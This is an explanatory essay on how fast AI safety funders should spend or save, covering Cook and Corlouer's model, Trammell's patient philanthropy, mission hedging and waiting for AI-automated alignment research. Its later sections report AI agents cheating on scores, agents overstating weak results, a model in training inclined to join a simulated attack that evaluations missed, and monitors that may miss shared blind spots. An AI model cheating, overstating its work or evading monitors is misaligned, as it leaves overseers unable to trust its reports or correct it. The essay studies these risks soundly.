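Cook supplied the inputs, and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The ones that describe research and influence are:

| Input | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on yearly spending, *η* | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Extra growth from doubling a year's spending | 23% | 15% |
| Effect of the existing stock, *α* | 0 | 0.3 |
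| Yearly depreciation, *δ* | 3% | 25% |
| Cook's 90 percent interval for depreciation | 1% to 20% | 15% to 300% |

With an exponent of 0.3, returns diminish so steeply that spending $50 million in each of two years produces 62 percent more research than spending $100 million in one. This favours spreading the money out. In Cook and Corlouer's tests, the best early spending rate rose when they made returns diminish less steeply.

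To estimate how quickly research loses its value, Cook asked what share of current work on large language models would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. He guessed between 1 and 30 percent. The text gives a yearly loss of 12 percent for both guesses, which can't be right. Using the text's figure of 38 years, ln 0.01 / 38 is about −0.12 but ln 0.3 / 38 is about −0.03, so the 3 percent in the model is the rate for his optimistic guess of 30 percent. The 38 also looks like a slip, since 2050 was 28 years away in 2022. With 28 years, the rates are about 16 and 4 percent.

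The choice of rate matters because early research has to stay useful. If research loses value at 3 percent a year, 74 percent of it is still useful after ten years, compared with only 30 percent at 12 percent a year. Gan's rate for a ten-year development, 7 percent a year, lies between the two.

Influence fades far faster, because the companies a funder has influence over may fall behind or new ones may appear. This is a reason to buy influence late, but Cook also assumed that its price rises. He guessed that, compared with 2015, the same spending bought 90 percent as much influence in 2017 and 60 percent as much in 2022, a fall of about 8 percent a year from 2017 to 2022. Because influence grows only with the fifth root of spending, a funder would have to spend about 50 percent more each year to make up for this, and no ordinary investment grows that fast.

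*We need unhobbled donors*, an appeal from 2026, makes a similar point about politics. Candidates who care about AI safety are running for office now, the midterm elections are months away, and the campaigns of 2026 will shape what people run on in 2028. The appeal concludes that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot. This is plausible for elections but has less force for research, which has no fixed deadline.

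Cook and Corlouer also allowed for a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI in which the funder knows AGI is coming and can spend quickly. They left it out of their main results. When they included it, Cook assumed that it would last half a year and that a tenth of the money would be usable. He also assumed that doubling last-minute research spending would produce only 3.5 percent more research, since by then only a few people inside an AI laboratory might have the access needed to do useful work. For spending on influence, he assumed a gain of 7 percent. Even so, the alarm raised the model's measure of success by 36 percent, and an alarm that lasted a year and made a fifth of the money usable raised it by 56 percent.

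The fire-alarm equations have a fault, however. Cook meant to make late spending less productive by giving it a smaller exponent, but a smaller exponent lowers the result only when the amount is above one unit. If the unit is a million dollars, research spending of $500,000 a year produces more late than it would have earlier. The main results avoid this problem because they don't include an alarm.

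### What the model recommends

Cook and Corlouer varied the median date of AGI and the difficulty of the problem, which they expressed mainly as the chance that things would go well if AGI arrived immediately. In the table, the first figure is the share of capital to spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the gain in the chance of success compared with spending a flat 4 percent a year, which they used as a generous estimate of funders' spending rate at the time.

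| Chance of success if AGI came at once | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

On their estimate of $4 billion for AI risk, spending would range from about $200 million to $1.4 billion a year, compared with at most $120 million at the 3 percent they thought funders were spending. The gains are relative, so a gain of 15 percent turns a 30 percent chance of success into 34.5 percent. The bottom row gives ranges because the text has different figures for the same case in different places. One passage also puts the gain in the middle case at about 30 percent, while the published table has 14.9.

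If AGI is eight years away, a harder problem is a reason to spend faster, because the funder has no time to save up. If AGI is likely to take until 2040 or 2050, a harder problem is a reason to spend more slowly, because the funder can let the money grow and later pay for the stage where extra spending raises the chance of success most.

These rates are less drastic than they look, because Cook assumed that the money would grow by 20 percent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 percent over ten years, or about 14 percent on average. A funder who spent 12 percent a year would still be getting richer for much of the decade. Spending only the interest would therefore also mean giving away a lot. In most cases, the best schedule was between 5 and 15 percent better than that policy.

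At the standard inputs, moving from spending the interest to the best schedule improves the result about as much as having between a tenth and a third more money. Having 10 percent more money improves the result by 4.7 percent, and having 50 percent more improves it by 21.8 percent.

### When saving wins

Cook and Corlouer found a case where the funder should save even though AGI has a median date of 2030, but it requires several conditions at once. The chance of success must start very low (0.1 percent in their example) and rise steeply once preparedness reaches a level the funder can hope to afford within a few decades. Other disasters must be unlikely, with a discount rate of 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent. Influence must also stay fairly cheap or not matter much.

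A funder who can do almost nothing about an early AGI prepares for the chance that it comes late. Cotton-Barratt's model rules out this situation because it assumes logarithmic returns, which make neglected early work the most productive kind. If work on the early problem achieves nothing until it reaches some minimum amount, his argument for working on that problem fails.

Even with a median of 2050, the best schedule can still start with fast spending if research can't replace influence and influence is quickly losing its value or getting more expensive. Cook and Corlouer wanted more work on this bet on early spending in particular, because funders lose the chance to make it if they wait.

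### How far to trust the rates

The model has around 40 inputs that a user can set. In November 2022 Cook added a test that drew nearly all of them at random from ranges he thought plausible, then looked for the spending plan that did best on average. The best fixed rate was between 4 and 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterwards. These rates are well below most of those in the table, but still above the 3 percent rate at the time. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary.

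Cook expected the spending rates in that test to be higher without its fire alarm, but the original sensitivity tests had found that an alarm raises spending. Both could be true with different inputs, but nobody has explained the difference. The original tests also showed higher rates when research has to proceed in sequence, a result that Cook and Corlouer found surprising and left for later work.

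They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it counts only the research the funder pays for, though universities and AI companies also study safety. This omission is harmless if outsiders do little, but if they do most of the work, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that the returns to spending stay constant over time. In 2022, funders had too few staff to vet proposals and too few projects that could absorb a lot of money. Small early grants could help create larger projects, so the same dollar might achieve more in 2028 than in 2022. Spending faster overall could then be wasteful, even if those first grants are worth making at once.

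Another problem is Cook's 20 percent growth rate, which came from how fast the wealth behind effective altruism, the movement many AI safety donors belong to, had grown since 2015. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks later. Much of such growth also comes from new donors, who may turn up whether or not existing donors save. The model treats all the growth as a return on savings, which makes waiting look better than it is. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a separate stream of new donors and doubted that it would change much.

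The equations have no exact solution, so a program searches for the best schedule. It can settle on one that is better than similar schedules but worse than a very different one. Cook and Corlouer therefore described their gains as lower bounds.

They offered a second model as support for higher spending, but it mostly supports building capacity, as Ord recommended. It supports urgent work only for people who expect AGI within the decade. The funder in the model holds a stock of things that grow, such as skills, trust and people, and can use it up on immediate work that loses value quickly. If the median forecast for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses up to around 3 percent of the stock a year. If the median is 2030, it uses 5 to 10 percent.

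In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (December 2022), Cook estimated how much a funder loses by being wrong about AI timelines. He compared a timeline with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who is nearly certain of the later date but learns that the earlier one is right gains about 40 percent by switching to the best schedule for it. Switching in the other direction gains about 20 percent. If the problem is hard, however, the worst mistake is false confidence in the early date, because the funder spends money that could have grown. Changing the funder's confidence by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference. Checking the forecast therefore helps most when a funder is sure of either date, and helps little when she gives both a fair chance.

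Cook's list of posts runs to January 2025 and includes no corrected version of the main model, so the model's rates are still based on inputs from 2022. The rates also start from that year. Someone who now expects AGI in 2030 has four years left, whereas the funder in the table had eight.

### Money left over

A simpler model gives much lower spending rates. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, spending peaks at 3 percent a year if the median date for AGI is 2050, and at only 5 percent if the median is ten years away. With a median of 100 years, donors spend nothing for the first 50 years. One reason for the gap is that donors in the simpler model value money left over when AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well, so leftover money has no value to her. An earlier draft of the simpler model also gave leftover money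 no value, and donors in it spent a much larger share each decade.

A funder's views about the world after AGI affect how much she should spend before it. In a later comment, Cook guessed that capital most likely won't be useful by then, which would make more aggressive giving sensible. He also pointed out that his model leaves out labour, so it can't show whether there will be people to spend the money on.

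Both models assume that a single planner controls everyone's money. The economist Philip Trammell objected that when a funder controls only part of the money, her best spending rate depends on what the others spend.

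## Invest the money and give later

Trammell had already modelled two funders with separate budgets, and his model is the main theoretical argument for patient philanthropy, or investing now to give more later. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* suggests using the word "patient" only for people who think their community spends faster than it should. By that definition, a donor who favours spending 5 percent a year is patient if the other funders spend 10 percent and impatient if they spend 3 percent.

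### A patient donor among impatient ones

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, imagines two funders who pay for the same good, which benefits both of them whoever pays. They differ only in their discount rate, the yearly rate at which they count later benefits for less. A funder who held all the money should spend a fixed share of it each year:

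*α* = (*rγ* − *r* + *δ*) / *γ*

Here *r* is the return on investments, *δ* is the discount rate, and *γ* measures how steeply returns diminish within a single year. When *γ* is 1, the share equals the discount rate, so a donor who discounts the future at 1 percent a year gives away 1 percent of her money a year.

With two funders, the patient one may give nothing for decades. Suppose there is $1 billion for a cause, *γ* is 1 and investments return 5 percent. A patient donor holds $100 million and discounts at 1 percent. Everyone else, treated as one funder, holds $900 million and discounts at 5 percent. She would like the cause to receive $10 million in the first year, which is 1 percent of the total, but the others spend $47 million. Since that is already more than she wants spent that year, she invests all her money and waits for theirs to run out.

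If the others have *B* dollars and discount at *δ*, and she has *b* dollars and discounts at *d*, she starts giving after

*T* = ln(1 + (*Bδ* / *bd*) · *e*^(*d*/*δ* − 1)) / *δ*

years. In the example *T* is 61. By then her $100 million has grown to $2.1 billion, and she gives away 1 percent of it a year, starting at $21 million. The wait depends mainly on her share of the money:

| Her share of all the money | Years before she gives anything |
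|---|---|
| 1% | 108 |
| 10% | 61 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 90% | 4 |

A small difference in patience can greatly change when a funder gives. If she discounts the future at 4.9 percent and the other funders at 5, she still waits 46 years. If they all discount at 5 percent, it makes no difference who pays when, as long as the total is right.

This case has no end date. Suppose instead that everyone knows the danger will arrive in 20 years and that money spent after that achieves nothing. By the same reasoning, she waits nearly 17 years and spends about $230 million in the last three.

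The others gain from moving first. They know that she will pay later, so they spend a little faster than they would on their own, and total spending drops from $47 million a year to $21 million when she takes over. Both sides would prefer smoother spending, and Trammell shows that they can agree on it if each can see what the other spends and can return to the old pattern when the other cheats.

American law requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5 percent of their assets a year. Trammell found that when a patient funder is small enough, such a rule is almost as bad for the funder as losing the whole budget. In the example, the donor would do as well with about $80 and no rule as with $100 million and the rule, because she could leave the $80 to grow for some 340 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the model relies heavily on centuries of undisturbed compound growth.

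### Learning, and whether this is the time

Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will help, gives patient donors another reason to wait. Suppose learning makes each dollar 3 percent more effective every year and investments return 5 percent. A dollar invested for 20 years would then achieve nearly five times as much as a dollar spent today. But if the best opportunities also become 8 percent more expensive each year, almost all of that gain disappears. Some of the learning also depends on early research, as Ord acknowledged.

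*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) gives a more general reason to expect better opportunities later. Its title comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that humanity was going through "its most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill, who had raised the question on the EA Forum in September 2019, doubted this claim. If humanity lasts another million years, and each of those 10,000 centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is 0.01 percent. We would need extraordinarily strong evidence to raise that to even odds. He also pointed to the growth of knowledge. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future understood very little about what would shape it, and people in 2400 may think the same about us.

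The first argument depends heavily on treating every century as equally likely to be the decisive one. But a decisive event, such as extinction or a permanent world government, can happen only once. If each century has a 10 percent chance of being decisive, provided no earlier one was, then the first century's chance is 10 percent and the hundredth's is about 0.0003 percent. On that assumption, it would not be very surprising if an early century were the decisive one.

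AI is the most obvious candidate for such an event. If advanced AI either kills people or settles who holds power, later donors will have much less left to influence. A funder has reason to spend early if she thinks the years before advanced AI are a better time to spend than any later date her savings are likely to reach, even if she doubts that this is the most influential century of all time. MacAskill himself told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. But one commenter on the forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished* wrote that Trammell's opinions, including his doubt that we live at the most important time, "have aged very well".

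### When patience doesn't matter

Even a patient funder may do better to spend now. Trammell's paper includes a case in which spending lowers that year's chance of extinction, and the benefit lasts for as long as humanity does. At a 5 percent return, $1 kept for ten years becomes $1.63. If a dollar in ten years prevents less than about 61 percent as much risk as a dollar does now, the $1.63 prevents less risk than the original dollar would have, and the benefit starts ten years later, so patient and impatient funders should both spend now. If a dollar still prevents 80 percent as much, waiting prevents about 30 percent more risk, and a patient funder may want to wait while an impatient one doesn't.

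For AI safety, the main question is how quickly the price of reducing risk is rising, and nobody has measured that. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a recent defence of giving later, says there is "no simple model or empirical finding" for it. *Patient vs urgent longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, tentatively favours spending at current levels, both for people who expect the most important decisions to come soon and for people who expect them much later. It is even slightly more favourable to saving for people who expect them soon.

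### One budget or many

The standard way to plan charitable spending goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, who worked out in 1928 how fast to use up invested capital. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies his model to a cause with only one donor. Cook and Corlouer also assumed a single donor.

Trammell thought Cook and Corlouer's approach was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget, provided that AI developers and other outsiders behaved the same whatever she did. A funder who controls only part of the budget faces a game, because other funders may change their plans when she changes hers. Games become very hard to solve as modellers add realistic detail, so Trammell's own model has few parts. This partly explains why his conclusions differ from theirs. He didn't know whether the assumption of one big actor was close enough to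 the truth for AI safety, but said it might well be.

Cook replied that it probably was. The project began as a study of funding to prevent AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale, where there is pretty much one large funder. He granted that funding to prevent AI catastrophe in general fits the assumption less well, but said those funders share a goal. Trammell's model suggests that a shared goal is enough only if the funders also agree on when to spend.

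The difference matters a great deal to a small donor. If the whole field has $4 billion, as Cook and Corlouer estimate, their rate of 12 percent a year means it should spend $480 million this year. If one donor holds $100 million of that money and the others spend 3 percent of the remaining $3.9 billion, or $117 million, the gap is $363 million. She should then spend her whole $100 million at once, since 12 percent of it would barely reduce the gap. If the others are already spending 15 percent, she should spend nothing. If they cut a dollar for every dollar she adds, the total stays the same and her plan hardly matters.

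Trammell's patient donor waits because other donors will have run out of money later. In AI safety, other donors may instead have more to give later, since much of their wealth is in shares that they can't yet sell. Manifund, a charity that runs a platform for funding projects, makes this argument in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). Its example is a donor with $1 billion who could provide half of this year's funding or wait until her investments have grown tenfold. By then, other donors who also hold AI shares would be giving $1 trillion a year instead of $100 billion, and her $10 billion would be about 1 percent of the total.

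Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of all funding, much as on Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve. This strongly favours early giving, perhaps too strongly if most early projects are poor. The comparison also depends on how much of the later money will go to AI safety. If donors give most of it to hospitals and universities, the patient donor's share of AI safety funding will be far larger than 1 percent.

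### Owning the thing you fear

If a donor who is saving thinks her money will be most useful when AI advances quickly, she can buy assets that would gain most in that case, such as shares in chip makers and AI companies. People call this mission hedging.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and she can buy either an index fund or AI shares:

| One dollar invested in | If AI advances fast | If AI advances slowly | Average |
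|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| AI shares | $2.00 | $0.40 | $1.20 |

The index fund has the higher average return. But if a dollar does three times as much good when AI advances fast, the AI shares are worth an average of (2.00 × 3 + 0.40) / 2 = 3.2 units of good, and the index fund is worth 2.5. The AI shares do more good whenever a dollar does more than about 1.13 times as much good in the fast case as in the slow one.

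In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 conversation, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson say that such a donor could plausibly see returns of 10 to 100 times, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in advanced AI. One reader of Manifund's reply objected that if outsized returns were this easy, everyone able to follow the advice should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street instead. That is a reasonable objection to the size of the returns, but mission hedging doesn't require beating the market. The AI shares in the example do more good despite a lower average return.

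The case for holding AI stocks and giving later depends on money being scarce when AI advances fast. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one speaker estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors together hold perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy at current valuations. If AI advances quickly, they will have far more, so an extra dollar may do less good than it would in a slump. A donor whose wealth doesn't come from AI might therefore do better to hold ordinary assets, in case AI companies crash and the other safety funders run short of money.

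Owning AI shares also creates a conflict of interest. A funder who gets richer when AI companies grow has a financial reason to avoid paying for campaigns to slow them down. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* worried that advisers to such donors might not recommend grants for pause advocacy even to their other clients. The commenter also thought organisations that take this money could easily be portrayed as a lobbying arm of Anthropic's shareholders, and found it harder to suggest remedies than to list the problems. Selling the shares would remove most of the conflict, but it would also remove the hedge.

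### What can go wrong with saved money

A catastrophe may come before the donor has given anything. One way to allow for this is to raise the discount rate. If the earlier example includes a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction, the patient donor discounts at 6 percent and the others at 10. She now starts giving after 24 years, and humanity has only about a 30 percent chance of lasting that long. She still waits because the others spend $99 million in the first year, and she would want a total of only $60 million. But this assumes that spending can't prevent extinction. A donor who wants to reduce AI risk is paying to lower that 5 percent, so the extra discounting leaves out her main reason to give early.

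The people who control the money may also change their minds, or their successors may have other aims. If the chance of this is 2 percent a year, about 29 percent of funds will still serve their original purpose after 61 years, compared with 92 percent after four. This risk, which philanthropists call value drift, is therefore serious for a plan that lasts generations but fairly small for one that ends around 2030. MacAskill and Davidson discuss handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. This protects the purpose, but the founder can't correct a bad constitution later. Sceptics also point to the many old charities that have failed. Trammell has replied that many of them may never have been meant to be permanent.

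Governments may take the money or force donors to spend it. Trammell's paper mentions fears in 1961 that very long-lived trusts would "shatter the nation's financial structure". In 2021 two US senators introduced a bill to impose payout rules on donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity. These held almost $150 billion at the time. One critic sees an approximately 100 percent chance that countries will outlaw patient foundations if they grow as large as the calculations imply. Trammell has answered that his argument is compatible with a significant risk of expropriation every year. A 2 percent yearly risk of losing everything is roughly equivalent to cutting a 5 percent return to 3 percent, which would still double the money in about 24 years. His answer is weaker against the critic's worry that the risk grows with the fund.

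Nobody can measure these dangers well, so *Reverse-engineering the philanthropic discount rate* suggests starting from the discount rate of ordinary investors, which economists can estimate from market returns, and adjusting it for how philanthropists differ. This works best for dangers that investors also face. It works less well for the danger that a foundation will drift from its founder's aims, because investors have little reason to care about that.

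Finally, the money may survive but be of little use. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* (2020) raised the possibility that people in the future will be so rich that a gift achieves very little. With AI, there is a worse possibility: a donor's shares could be worth a fortune on paper while a small group or an AI system controls everything that matters. MacAskill and Davidson reply that AGI isn't a hard deadline and that there may be excellent things to buy in the first years after it arrives. Even if they are right, the worse case could still happen, so a donor who saves for those years is also betting that property rights will last into them.

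### The fund, and its supporters now

The best-known institution built on these ideas is small. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, launched a fund in 2021 to hold donations for the moment when they can do most good, which could be centuries away. Trammell sits on its management committee. According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, it now holds $3,249,320, initially invested in a low-fee global index fund. It makes one small grant a year to keep its committee in practice:

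| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Knowledge about reducing existential risks | $2,000 |
| August 2024 | UK policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology | $2,600 |
| September 2025 | METR, a nonprofit that measures how quickly AI is improving | $5,393 |

The three grants add up to about 0.3 percent of the fund. The fund will consider investments tied to its mission when it reaches $10 million, and it will become an independent charity after ten years, or earlier if it reaches $100 million. At a 5 percent return and no new donations, it would need about 23 years to reach $10 million and 70 to reach $100 million. The managers described 2025 as a quiet year. They promise to step in at an extraordinary time, and evidently they didn't think AI had brought one yet.

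Trammell still defends the general case. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a forum post from December 2025, argued that a donor with $10 billion could give it to poor people, who could invest it themselves at a 7 percent return and have $8.68 trillion by 2126. Trammell answered that people tend to save less than would be best for them and their descendants, so a donor can help them by being more patient than they are. He added that giving now could still be better than waiting 100 years in particular. His answer doesn't apply to AI risk, because safety research has no recipients who could invest the money instead.

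MacAskill still wants large donors to save, but for years instead of centuries. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. According to Manifund, a draft of his suggested that a large donor might give 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks it should be 30 to 50 percent. A commenter on the forum copy of *Contra MacAskill* suggested that MacAskill cares less about preventing catastrophe than about steering humanity towards the best of the futures in which it survives. For someone with that priority, money available while AI is improving rapidly could be worth more than money spent on safety beforehand.

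## Hold resources until AI systems can do the research

MacAskill wants large donors to wait a few years because he expects money to buy far more by then. AI progress may speed up sharply once AI systems do most of the work of developing AI, a period called an intelligence explosion. In their Forethought conversation, he and Davidson argue for spending most philanthropic money during that period. Organisations grow slowly today because good staff are hard to find, and AI systems that could replace human workers would remove that limit. They would have AI systems research biodefence, information security and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside AI models, as well as neglected subjects that need only thought, such as population ethics.

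Under MacAskill's draft figure of 5 percent before the end of 2029, a donor with $10 billion would give away about $500 million in the next three years. Under Manifund's 30 to 50 percent, the same donor would give $3 billion to $5 billion. According to Manifund, MacAskill would still fund the good opportunities available now, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the whole field. He thinks the best use of money today is often whatever lets a donor give more, and give it more effectively, at the crucial time.

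Some people go further and claim that most useful safety work will happen "at crunch time", so work done now matters little. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a critic suspects that this view reflects a lack of ideas, but grants that it has some logic. The value of funding work now depends heavily on which of the two models is right. Suppose people do 1,000 researcher-years of safety work and AI systems then do the equivalent of 100,000. If the AI work adds to the human work, 10 percent more human work raises the total by about 0.1 percent. If the AI work multiplies the human work, 10 percent more human work raises the final result by 10 percent.

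### How long the danger has to hold off

If the price of a unit of research halves every *N* months, a dollar held for *t* months buys 2^(*t*/*N*) times as much research as a dollar spent today. For example, if the price halves every year, a dollar held for two years buys four times as much.

The extra research helps only if it arrives in time. Suppose the danger comes in *D* months and developers need *L* months to turn findings into protection, so the last useful purchase is in month *D* − *L*. Suppose also that a unit of research done now is worth *k* units bought then, because it trains people and gives later researchers something to build on. Waiting wins when

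*D* > *L* + *N* × log₂ *k*.

If *L* is six months, the danger has to be at least this far away:

| Value of one early unit, in late units (*k*) | Price halves every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 4 | 18 months | 30 months | 54 months |
| 10 | 26 months | 46 months | 86 months |

If early research is worth less than late research, as Ord guessed in 2014, waiting is better as long as there is time left to use the results. Returns on savings also favor waiting. If the price of research halves every 12 months and the money doubles every 24, the amount of research a saved dollar can buy doubles every eight months.

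Nobody knows *D*, but we can assign probabilities to it. Suppose early and late research are equally useful and the danger is equally likely to arrive in each month, given that it hasn't come yet. Holding money then yields more research on average if the price of research halves in less time than the median wait for the danger. If the price halves every year and there is an even chance of danger within two years, waiting a year doubles the research but has only a 71 percent chance of being in time, so it yields 1.41 times as much research on average. Diminishing returns can cancel this gain. If progress grows with the square root of research, doubling the research multiplies progress by only 1.41, and 1.41 × 0.71 is 1, so the funder gains nothing by waiting.

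### What AI researchers could do in 2026

The best evidence that the price is falling comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to fix, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and got back a score combining three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results. An automatic check rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

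The scores rose for all ten faults. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model every time, and the chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On the four faults where a human idea worked, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat it.

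Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents therefore passed the best human idea after about $170 in fees, whereas the four or so ideas that people submitted for each fault cost up to $5,000 in their time. Neither figure includes the cost of chips. The comparison also favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and try again. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. These are prices on one date, so a funder can't tell from them how fast the price is falling.

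In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 agents worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than their own. After 60 hours, the version they had trained scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent. This supports the other half of the argument for waiting, which is that researchers can now test fixes on nearly the strongest model a company has, something nobody could do in 2014. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains survive further training on other tasks.

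The experiments also depended on earlier human work. For the fault of agreeing with users, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on one approach people published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research from one run, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29 percent. That is a single run on one fault, but it suggests that what AI labour can achieve depends partly on earlier research. People also built the benchmarks, and agents that trained against only one didn't find fixes that worked elsewhere.

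Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and extra money for chips. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' versions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

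The agents tested good hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. More money wouldn't have helped, since each agent left over half of its model budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models.

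Research from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of AI agents building benchmarks, found that people are still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that current agents are not good enough at finding reward hacks, which are tricks that raise a score without doing the task. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly looks for a model's weaknesses and trains them away, keeping a change only if it passes a fixed test. As in Anthropic's study, the automation works because somebody decided beforehand what counts as an improvement.

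The price of research without an agreed score, then, doesn't halve smoothly, because AI can't yet do that research at any price, though it may become able to at some point. A funder who waits for that point needs it to come well before the danger does.

### Checking what the AI found

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), doubt that waiting will work even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. On some fuzzy tasks, people also make systematic errors. Deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release depends on several of these. Nobody can safely test the system in a dangerous situation, so people have to judge how much tests on weaker models or in artificial settings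 reveal about it.

Training on human approval makes AI systems' mistakes harder to catch, because it removes the ones reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is in a test.

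Many studies may also share the same mistake. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one method for detecting deception, and that method has a 5 percent chance of not working, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 percent. Copies of one AI system share their training and probably many blind spots. In Anthropic's study, an automated monitor flagged suspicious attempts, and Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the agents were also Opus 4.8, so the monitoring may have missed tricks that the model doesn't recognise as cheating.

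Automated checks have already failed in one case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Anthropic model, still in training, that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations had not detected this tendency.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the main reason for optimism. Companies that want AI to do valuable work of any kind need to check that work, so they will put a lot of effort into learning how. But he warns that mistakes in other fields may matter less than mistakes in safety research, that some safety research may be harder to judge than other science, and that the solutions may come too late in an intelligence explosion. He is more hopeful about safety research that people can check by experiment, which includes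 the tasks that Anthropic's agents did well.

### A window of months

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* estimates that the decisive period will last between three months and three years. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If each round of research takes 48 hours, as Anthropic's runs did, 45 consecutive rounds fit in 90 days. If the worst faults appear only when a model works alone for days, and a round takes three weeks, only four fit. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could improve more slowly than capabilities, because they expect feedback on making models more capable to be easier to get than feedback on making them safe. A funder could then run out of time even with plenty of AI researchers.

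Computing power is another limit. Suppose a project needs $150 of labour and $50 of computing. If AI does the labour for $4, the cost falls from $200 to $54. If a rush for chips then quadruples the price of computing, the cost rises to $204 and the saving disappears. The companies that own the chips and the best models could also keep them for their own research, and even a donor with billions could not make them share. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* similarly suggests that computing power may limit safety methods that require training large models, however many AI researchers there are.

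The same post lists improvements that AI labour would barely speed up. A single improvement to hardware or physical security can take months or years. So can changing how a company's staff behave, especially if they have to become as careful as soldiers. MacAskill similarly worries that giving well on a large scale may require learning from one real result after another, and that no amount of AI labour can compress this. Manifund thinks new organisations also need time to build trust and legitimacy, and that donors get better at giving by giving. It also objects to MacAskill's suggestion that a foundation could hand its work to an aligned AI. It says that giving a later AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over.

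Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that handing the work to AI systems is probably the best option for people who are out of time. But it warns that a rushed handover carries huge risks, and says that buying more time would be much better. On this view, a funder who expects to rely on AI systems to do the research should pay for work that makes the handover safer.

### What can wait

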